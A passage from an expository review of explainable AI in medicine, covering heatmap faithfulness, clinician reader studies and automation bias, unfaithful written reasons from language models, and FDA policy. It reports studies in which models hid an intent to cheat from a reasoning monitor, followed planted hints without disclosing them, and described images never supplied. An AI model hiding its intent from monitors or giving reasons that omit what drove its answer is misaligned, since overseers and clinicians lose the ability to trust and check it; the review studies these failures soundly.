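| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing each input, but the two inputs it ranks highest are nearly useless without the others, producing a score of only 1. This can happen because the inputs work in combination, as findings on a scan often do.

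Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria and argue that measurement error is not the main cause of the disagreement. A heatmap comes without a statement of what it is supposed to show. It could mean that the highlighted region is enough to produce the score, that the score depends on the region, or that the brightness of each part is proportional to its effect. One of these claims can be true of a heatmap while another is false. The radiology framework by Savage and colleagues similarly distinguishes between sufficient and necessary regions.

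On this view, the purpose of an explanation should determine the test. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Official guidance says the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered" and suggests which other applicants to compare the person with. Lawmakers have not been this specific about diagnostic AI, but the clinical task can still narrow the choice of test. If the purpose is to warn radiologists about shortcuts, a tester should check whether the score depends on the highlighted region, because a model that relies on a chest drain will change its answer when the drain is removed from the image.

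The four-input model is artificial, so it proves that such conflicts are possible but doesn't show how common they are. Qiu's study of chest X-rays found signs of them in real data, where a second measure of faithfulness did not rank the heatmap methods consistently. A manufacturer that tested its heatmap against all eight criteria could report whichever one made it look best, unless it had to write down in advance what the heatmap was meant to show.

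## Experiments on clinicians who see explanations

Rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers cannot check this by testing the model alone, so they have asked clinicians to make diagnoses with and without explanations. These experiments suggest that explanations often increase trust in the AI and sometimes improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right. There is little evidence that they improve accuracy when the AI is wrong.

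Average accuracy over all cases can hide the difference between an explanation's effect when the AI is right and its effect when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 2 percentage points in those cases but lowers it by 10 points in the rest. The overall change is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8 points. A reader who saw only this figure would conclude that the explanation helped slightly, although it made clinicians worse at catching the AI's errors.

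### Heatmaps from a biased model

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave advice from a deliberately biased AI to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short descriptions) of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

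The clinicians judged two vignettes without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table shows the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

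| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians made three assessments per vignette, according to The Hospitalist, so each made nine with the biased model. An 11.3-point fall in accuracy is therefore about one extra wrong assessment per clinician.

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. They could have had no benefit or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would have done worse than with no AI.

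The heatmaps showed signs of the model's bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps still had most of the drop in accuracy seen in those who didn't. One possible reason is that clinicians had to infer from a coloured patch of bone that the model had linked old age with a disease, and they may never have seen a biased model before.

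### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary information. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, says the clearest estimate of its size in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

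| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Clinicians' confidence is not a reliable safeguard either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when a decision-support tool was right and 40.0% accurate when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy.

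Automation bias is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may pass on its conclusion instead of an independent assessment.

A plausible explanation could make the bias worse by seeming to confirm the AI's answer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the model relied on it. But the map shows only which area supposedly influenced the model, not which feature in that area. The dermatologist may then agree with the AI for a reason of her own while believing that she has checked the AI's reasoning.

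### Boxes that speed up agreement

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested whether the type of explanation affects how readily physicians accept an AI's advice on chest X-rays. They compared local explanations, which concern the individual scan, with global explanations, which concern how the model works in general. The local explanation was a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's scan similar to it.

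The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 166 were in residency. Each read eight cases with advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Three radiologists had prepared the boxes and comparison images by hand.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
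| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

The advantage of boxes was statistically significant when the advice was right. It appeared among radiologists only when ChestAId's reported confidence was low, and among other physicians only when that confidence was high.

When the advice was wrong, physicians were 2.5 points less accurate with boxes, but the difference was not significant. An interval calculated from the counts runs from roughly 11 points worse to 6 points better, and would probably be wider if it accounted for each physician having read several cases. The experiment therefore can't show whether boxes make errors harder to catch.

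The clearest warning is that boxes made physicians' diagnoses agree with the advice faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues describe this quick agreement as "reliance without verification". Physicians' usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the effect.

The study had no group without an explanation, so it can show that boxes work better than typical X-rays as explanations, but not that either works better than no explanation.

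### Trust without a clear gain in accuracy

In a 2024 melanoma experiment, Chanda and colleagues compared an AI with and without explanations, and measured trust separately from accuracy. The AI looked for visual characteristics that dermatologists use, and diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two that suggest melanoma. Its explanations named the characteristics it detected and outlined them on the image.

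The experiment had three phases, at least two weeks apart, in which 116 clinicians diagnosed the same images. They worked alone in the first phase, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. Chanda and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a clinician identified correctly. Balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% in the first phase to 72.3% in the second and 73.2% in the third, but the second increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.34).

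Clinicians' ratings of their trust in the AI rose much more clearly, by 17.5% when they saw explanations (interval 13.7% to 21.6%), and confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%. In the third phase, clinicians were also told how strong the AI's evidence was, but they trusted the AI about equally when it was certain and when it was not (6.95 and 6.96 out of 10).

Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, their agreement with it rose from 63.0% without explanations to 67.9% with them. The interval for this increase, −1.2 to 10.9 points, includes zero but lies mostly above it.

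There was some evidence that clinicians trusted the AI more when its explanations were plausible to them. When the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more if its reasons overlapped with those they had given in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). The correlation was slightly negative for harmless moles, perhaps because the AI often gave a reason that many clinicians rejected.

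*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, also reports that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. In one of the four, 70% of pathologists agreed that their trust had increased, but self-reports like this cannot show whether the trust was deserved.

### Trials with better results

Some later experiments did find gains in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and a more accurate AI that showed only its most confident explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation. The reported P value of 0.013 implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points.

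However, every dermatologist saw the images first with only the AI's diagnosis and then again with explanations. Some of the gain could therefore come from seeing the images twice, although the researchers cite evidence that physicians remember medical images poorly. Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, but explanations made no significant difference to the number of points when the AI was wrong.

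The strongest favourable result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. One group saw only the AI's output and the other also saw explanations. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 points (interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected about 90.4% of diseased cases, so the gain probably came from fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that explanations can improve decisions overall, but the results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

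A smaller experiment found almost no gain from adding a heatmap to an AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain MRI scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The difference the heatmap made was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

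Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations by randomly assigning 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each group diagnosed 20 patients from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw a different type of output from GPT-4, an older language model: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

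Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). But asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers, which were right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% without, so these radiologists had better advice as well as a longer explanation. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three types of output were equally right or wrong.

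Spitzer and colleagues argue that reasoning helps physicians reject wrong advice. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with a list of diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis. Radiologists adopted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% of wrong single diagnoses and 63.3% to 80.0% of wrong diagnoses at the top of a list. The reasoning may have done little more than avoid the harm that the list caused.

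There is some evidence that explanations can help clinicians handle wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The benefit probably also depends on the kind of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, explanations based on individual lesions helped radiologists notice local mistakes, but not mistakes in how the AI determined the stage.

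Many studies cannot help answer this question because they tested only correct advice. Examples include *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* and Gaube and colleagues' study of arrows on X-rays.

### The missing arm in a reader study

Reader studies usually compare a whole device with no device, so they measure the combined effect of its score and its heatmap:

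effect of the device = effect of the score + extra effect of the heatmap

A third arm, in which clinicians see the score without the heatmap, would separate them:

1. The clinician reads the scan alone.
2. The clinician also sees the AI's score.
3. The clinician also sees the score and the heatmap.

The difference between the third and second arms is the effect of the heatmap. Several of the experiments above had all three arms, so we can see what a two-arm study of the same clinicians would have found. All figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

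| Experiment | AI output alone, compared with no AI | Output and explanation, compared with no AI | Explanation's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | +6.1 | +7.0 | +0.9 |
| Brain MRI | +5.2 | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| Respiratory failure, standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Respiratory failure, biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.3 |

A two-arm study would report only the middle column of results. For melanoma, the manufacturer could truthfully say that clinicians were 7 points more accurate with its explainable AI, although nearly all of the gain came from the diagnosis rather than the explanation. The biased AI would look harmful, and the study could not show whether the explanation had reduced or increased the harm.

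In their research, Lago and colleagues at the FDA propose a similar comparison. Users would do the task with and without the explanation, which would count as useful if they performed better or finished faster with it. The speed criterion needs care, because the boxes in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues also saved time when the advice was wrong.

The extra arm works only if the AI gives identical output in the second and third arms, and it did not in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Manufacturers should also vary the order of the conditions or use separate groups, to avoid the practice effect that may have helped the dermatologists in 2025.

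A fourth arm could show clinicians a fake explanation, such as a heatmap made for another patient's scan. If clinicians do as well with the fake explanation as with the real one, the content of the real explanation is not helping them.

Studies also need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. This requires enough errors to study, and an AI that is 90% accurate makes only 20 in a test of 200 scans. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A reviewer could then count how often clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to match the AI's wrong one, and compare the arms with and without the explanation.

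### How far vignettes resemble practice

Most of these experiments took place online, with no patient at risk and no queue of other scans to read. Clinicians might check an AI more carefully when a mistake could harm someone, or less carefully when they are tired and short of time. Vignettes could therefore exaggerate or understate automation bias.

The error rate is also artificial. ChestAId was wrong in a quarter of cases, and half of the AI predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians came from the biased model. Researchers need frequent errors to measure their effect, but frequent errors may make clinicians more wary. A radiologist who has seen a product get hundreds of cases right in a row might be less likely to question its next mistake.

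The 2025 melanoma study also selected its cases, using only lesions that a doctor had considered suspicious enough to biopsy, whereas most moles in a clinic are clearly harmless. The dermatologists could not see the patient's history, which might have alerted them to a wrong diagnosis.

These limits affect the size of the effects more than the comparison between explanations and no explanations, because both groups work under the same artificial conditions. But vignette studies cannot show how clinicians adapt over months of use. Clinicians may learn to recognise misleading heatmaps, or stop looking at heatmaps altogether.

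### Useful without being faithful, and the reverse

The X-ray arrows that Gaube and colleagues tested and the boxes that Prinster and colleagues tested did not come from a model, so they could be useful without being faithful to anything. With a real model, making an explanation more useful can make it less faithful. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, calculated how much each input, such as blood glucose, contributed to a model's recommended insulin dose. They chose the explanation that minimised the sum of two penalties, one for failing to match the model's output and one for conflicting with medical knowledge. Whenever the second penalty changes the result, the explanation fits the model less closely than it could have. Junior clinicians nevertheless chose doses more accurately with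 the system's help. If the model had learned a medically unreasonable rule, this method could have hidden it from them.

An explanation can also accurately describe how a model reached its answer without helping clinicians. The melanoma AI of 2024 calculated its diagnosis from the characteristics it listed, but clinicians were not significantly more accurate when they saw the list. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps showed the biased model's fault, but its advice still misled clinicians even when they saw the heatmaps.

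A three-arm reader study would therefore not replace a test of faithfulness. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a hospital's marker, but its heatmap highlights the diseased part of the lung. At hospitals where the marker still predicts pneumonia, the heatmap would probably help radiologists, and the study would measure a real benefit in the third arm. At a hospital that does not use the marker, the model could miss pneumonia, and radiologists there could not have foreseen this from the earlier heatmaps.

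## Written reasons from language models

Clinical tools built on language models can return a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons or a cited guideline, or draft a full radiology report. The reasons are often highly plausible, but tests on medical questions suggest that they omit facts that changed the answer and include facts that did not. A cited guideline can still help a clinician check a recommendation, even if the model did not use the guideline to produce it.

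### Why plausible reasons can be unconnected to the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the software picks one. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, in which "pneumonia" often appears near "fever" and "opacity in the lower lobe". So after a model answers "pneumonia", it is likely to mention an opacity, whether or not an opacity affected the answer.

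A model asked to write its reasons before its answer, a method known as chain-of-thought, can still produce an answer that makes no use of those reasons. The method looks safer because the reasons become part of the text from which the network calculates the answer, but the case is in that text too, and the network can calculate the answer from the case alone. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) classes chain-of-thought as intrinsic interpretability, alongside models that people can understand by design, and this classification is too generous. A points score always uses its stated reasons, because it reaches its result by adding up the points.

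Some developers acknowledge the problem. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that drafts radiology reports, notes that such models tend to present answers as fluent text "without surfacing the basis for them". It describes the product's own explanation methods as exploratory.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model, Qwen 2.5, on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, apparently by using patterns in the questions. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, some indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. None of these explanations could be faithful, because the model had never received an image, but a radiologist judging their plausibility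 would probably have accepted many of them.

### Changing one fact in the case

Researchers usually test written reasons by changing or removing one fact in a case, much as the deletion test removes part of an image. They then ask the model again and check whether its answer changes and whether its reasons mention that fact.

| | Reasons mention the fact | Reasons leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Suggests faithfulness | Reasons omit something that mattered |
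| Answer stays the same | Reasons cite something that may not have mattered | Suggests faithfulness |

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this idea into a score. For medical questions, their method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the facts in the case, such as the patient's vital signs, and writes a version of the case without each one.
2. The researchers put the original case and each edited version to the model 50 times.
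3. For each fact, they estimate how much the model's answers shift without it (its effect) and how often the explanations imply that it mattered (its mention rate).
4. They estimate the correlation between effects and mention rates across the facts in each case, and average over the cases.

In symbols:

effect of a fact = D(P′ ‖ P)

faithfulness = correlation(effects, mention rates)

Here P is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and P′ is the set it gives after the fact is removed. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. A faithfulness of 1 means mention rates rise exactly in line with effects, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

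On 30 questions from US medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, while the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.34 and 0.30. The 90% intervals are too wide to rank the models reliably (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), but even their upper ends are well below 1.

One question concerned a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The model had to choose her long-term treatment. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

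| Fact | Effect on the answer | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status affected the choice of treatment more than any other fact in the case, but the explanations never mentioned it. A psychiatrist reading them would have concluded that the choice depended mainly on her vital signs and her refusal of treatment.

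In the deletion test by Bolla and colleagues, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time across six models. Oddly, the share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain several clues to the right answer, so removing one changes little. A model may also change an uncertain answer simply because it is asked again, which would make the deleted concept look important. Matton and colleagues reduce the effect of these chance changes by asking each question 50 times.

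More recent models also cite many facts that they do not seem to need. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, on 100 licensing-exam questions. Each model had to list its reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each step. When the researchers blanked out the words quoted for a single step, the model's answer changed only about 10% of the time.

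Removing a step slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues also say that removing a step improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading. When the original answer was wrong, they measured the share of removals that corrected it, and when it was right, the share that made it wrong. GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions in ways a clinician would notice, such as changing "acute" to "chronic" or altering the patient's sex. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. When a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to ask about the chronic form, Llama 3.1 8B continued to reason about the acute form.

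Xu and colleagues count all these cases as evidence that the reasoning is disconnected from the question. That seems too strict, because a faithful explanation can leave out a fact that made no difference. Two clinicians also checked 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually not a mistake. The mountain sickness example is a clearer failure because the reasoning misstates the question.

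The same study also found, more tellingly, that corrupting the written reasoning barely changed the models' accuracy, and that removing the instruction to reason did not reduce it. The written steps therefore seem to have contributed little to the answers. However, the models with readable reasoning were fairly small, and larger ones may depend more on what they write. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises a weakness of editing the reasoning as a test for medical models that read images. If the answer changes, the model may only be deferring to the text the tester supplied.

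### Hints that the reasons leave out

Testers can also add a misleading clue, as in a planted-shortcut test, so that they know what caused the answer to change. Afolabi and colleagues added hints such as "The correct answer is option B" to the exam questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, but the other two models almost never did.

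This is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasons than the deletion results, because the models had mostly given different answers without the hint. The same could happen in clinical use. If a referring doctor writes "probably pneumonia" on a request for a second opinion, a model might adopt that diagnosis and justify it with the patient's fever and cough. The doctor could then take the answer as independent confirmation when the model had only repeated the diagnosis in the referral.

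Researchers disagree about whether omitting a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the counterargument that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right if faithfulness requires only soundness, meaning that everything the model wrote is true of its calculation. But an explanation that omits the main cause of the answer is seriously incomplete, and a clinician has no way to notice the omission.

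These experiments also cover a narrow part of clinical work. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the "clearest gap" in existing evaluations. It describes the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest thing to a solution, but limited to multiple-choice questions, excluding free-text answers and patients followed over time.

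Training a model to write more acceptable reasons could make those reasons less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intent to cheat. The model learned to hide this intent but continued to cheat. A developer who rewarded a diagnostic model for reasons that clinicians liked might run a similar risk.

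### Descriptions of images

The simplest test of a model that reads images is to withhold the image. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose non-existent scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal results. The same problem could occur in a clinic whenever an upload fails.

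The researchers also tested four leading models on six image benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. A high score or a detailed description is therefore not good evidence that a model used the scan.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) put 400 medical questions to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, once with the correct image and once with an image from another question. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model described something it supposedly saw but gave the same answer for both images. Some of these answers may be legitimate, because two scans can both show a normal liver. More worryingly, the most accurate version, which was trained on medical images and rewarded only for correct answers, changed its answer less often when the image changed than the version without medical training did (39.8% compared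 with 48.2%). Their accuracy was 58.8% and 56.5% respectively.

A model can also report a finding because it fits the suspected diagnosis. Willauer (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, paired real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of patients. In a matched pair, for example, the X-ray suggests chickenpox pneumonia and the photograph shows the rash. In mismatched pairs, three leading models reported clinically significant findings that were not in the photograph 45% to 57.5% of the time, compared with 25% to 37.5% when given the same photographs alone. The models probably inferred these additional findings from the X-ray and reported them as visible in the photograph. A clinician who treated such a finding as separate evidence would in effect be counting the X-ray twice.

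An easier check is whether the reasons support the answer they accompany. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four small open models, using the standard categories for mammograms, in which 0 means that the patient needs more imaging and 1 means a normal result. On one mammogram in category 0, InternVL3-8B gave the correct category but described a normal breast. MedGemma-4B also described a normal breast and answered 1, which was incorrect but consistent with its description. Scoring only the category would favor InternVL3-8B, even though its description contradicted its answer.

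But a consistent response can still be unfaithful or wrong. In one of the study's datasets, both the category and the reasons were wrong in 56% to 92% of the responses with readable reasons, depending on the model.

Better training data may help. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists read chest X-rays while describing their reasoning aloud and tracing the areas they were considering. Models trained on this material did better on tests of whether they used the image, such as removing it or masking the relevant region. But the recordings contain the radiologists' reasons, not the model's, so training on them could also make unfaithful reasons more convincing.

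### Is a supporting citation enough?

Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and cites a guideline. A doctor can read the guideline to check whether it supports the drug for this patient, but this does not show whether the model chose the drug because of the guideline. A tester would need an experiment to find that out, such as changing the drug named in the copy of the guideline given to the model and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

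The difference matters for Criterion 4, under which US software can avoid device regulation only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

There is a good case that supporting evidence is enough. The criterion is meant to have clinicians rely on their own judgement. If the guideline and the patient's condition justify the antibiotic, the doctor has a sound reason to prescribe it, however the software arrived at its recommendation. Doctors treat colleagues' suggestions in much the same way.

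Two examples in the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support suggest the same. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies satisfies Criterion 4, partly because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails the criterion, partly because it does neither.

The opposing argument is that "basis" most naturally means whatever the software based its recommendation on. The FDA also faults another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, for not showing the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A study that the model found after choosing a treatment did not influence the choice. The chemotherapy example does not settle the question, because that software produces its ranking from the studies it displays, so they are both the supporting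 evidence and the actual reason for the ranking. A language model can cite studies that support its recommendation but were not the reason for it.

Citations can also leave out information that matters in practice. A model might cite a favourable trial and omit one that found serious side effects, and a doctor who read only the cited trial would not know about them. If a guideline allows three antibiotics, citing it supports all three equally and would not reveal that the model picked one because an old note happened to mention it.

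How well a citation supports a model's recommendation probably depends on how far the source settles the question. A drug label that forbids a combination of medicines is an adequate basis for a warning if the doctor can confirm that the patient takes both. A citation is much weaker support when the guideline leaves a choice or the evidence conflicts. It also cannot establish facts about the patient. A guideline can justify a follow-up scan for a lung nodule of a certain size, but the radiologist still has to look at the scan to confirm the nodule is there, and has to check every other finding in a draft radiology report the same way.

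A citation can be enough for a doctor treating one patient, but it is not enough for someone deciding whether to approve the product. A model that recommends the right drug for a bad reason may recommend the wrong one at another hospital, and the person approving it could not predict this from good citations for past recommendations.

### What the FDA has said about generative devices

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI-enabled devices. In November 2025 it considered generative AI devices for mental health.

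The FDA issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 asking for views on how to assess the risks of generative devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency is considering the technology's "unique risks" as well as its promise, Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. The paper does not set requirements. It has drawn more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

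The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, but asks the agency to refine this approach. Written reasons could make independence harder to assess. A manufacturer might argue that its device acts less independently because clinicians can check its reasons before following its advice. If the reasons are unfaithful, that check offers less protection than it appears to.

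Another proposal concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) explains that developers of these models could voluntarily submit information to the FDA in a "master file", which the agency would keep confidential. This could help when a device manufacturer knows little about how another company trained the underlying model. But the manufacturer can test whether written reasons omit a fact that changes the answer without a master file, by editing some cases, running its own product on them and reading the results.

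## Arguments over requiring explanations at all

Explanations of diagnostic AI often fail tests of faithfulness, and there is little evidence that they help clinicians catch the AI's errors. Some researchers conclude that regulators should require only proof that a device works. Others want developers to replace black boxes with models that people can follow. Still others argue that doctors and patients have a right to reasons, even if providing them makes the AI less accurate. These views conflict less than they seem to, because none supports showing clinicians untested explanations.

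### Proof that the device works

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy should therefore come before explanation in medical AI. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, a reply to this view, London holds that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are already commonplace in medicine.

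Plausible reasons have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed they were wrong.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, apply similar reasoning to regulation. They object to post-hoc explanations but not to models that people can read directly. A post-hoc explanation may not give the model's actual reasons, so it leaves the user with what they call "ersatz understanding". They want the FDA to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. They think medical AI could work the way drugs do. A doctor may know nothing about the trials behind a drug but can reasonably trust the FDA and the experts who examined them.

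Critics of a strict explanation requirement also warn that it would exclude models too complex to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in imaging and genetics. This has mostly not happened so far, since neither US nor EU law clearly requires a reason for each output.

Ghassemi and colleagues, also writing in 2021, object more narrowly. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge an individual output, because users rely on intuition to decide whether the explanation makes sense. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead.

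Cinà and colleagues accept this objection for images, because a heatmap does not show what the model recognised in the highlighted area. They think health records are different, because a doctor knows what a glucose value means and can consider whether it should matter. A list of weighted inputs is therefore easier to judge, but the doctor still needs to know that the model actually used the glucose value.

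They also reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that hospitals allow only specialists to operate radiography machines, because operators need some knowledge of how the machine works to control its failures. This is a good argument for training users and disclosing known failures, but a weaker one for heatmaps, since a radiographer does not need a separate account of how the machine produced each image.

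A more serious problem with the comparison is that a drug's label may give how often the drug works, but not why it will work for a particular patient. A heatmap is meant to explain the result for each patient, and a trial of the whole product does not test whether that explanation is correct. The comparison therefore supports selling a well-tested device that shows only a score, but not adding an untested explanation to it.

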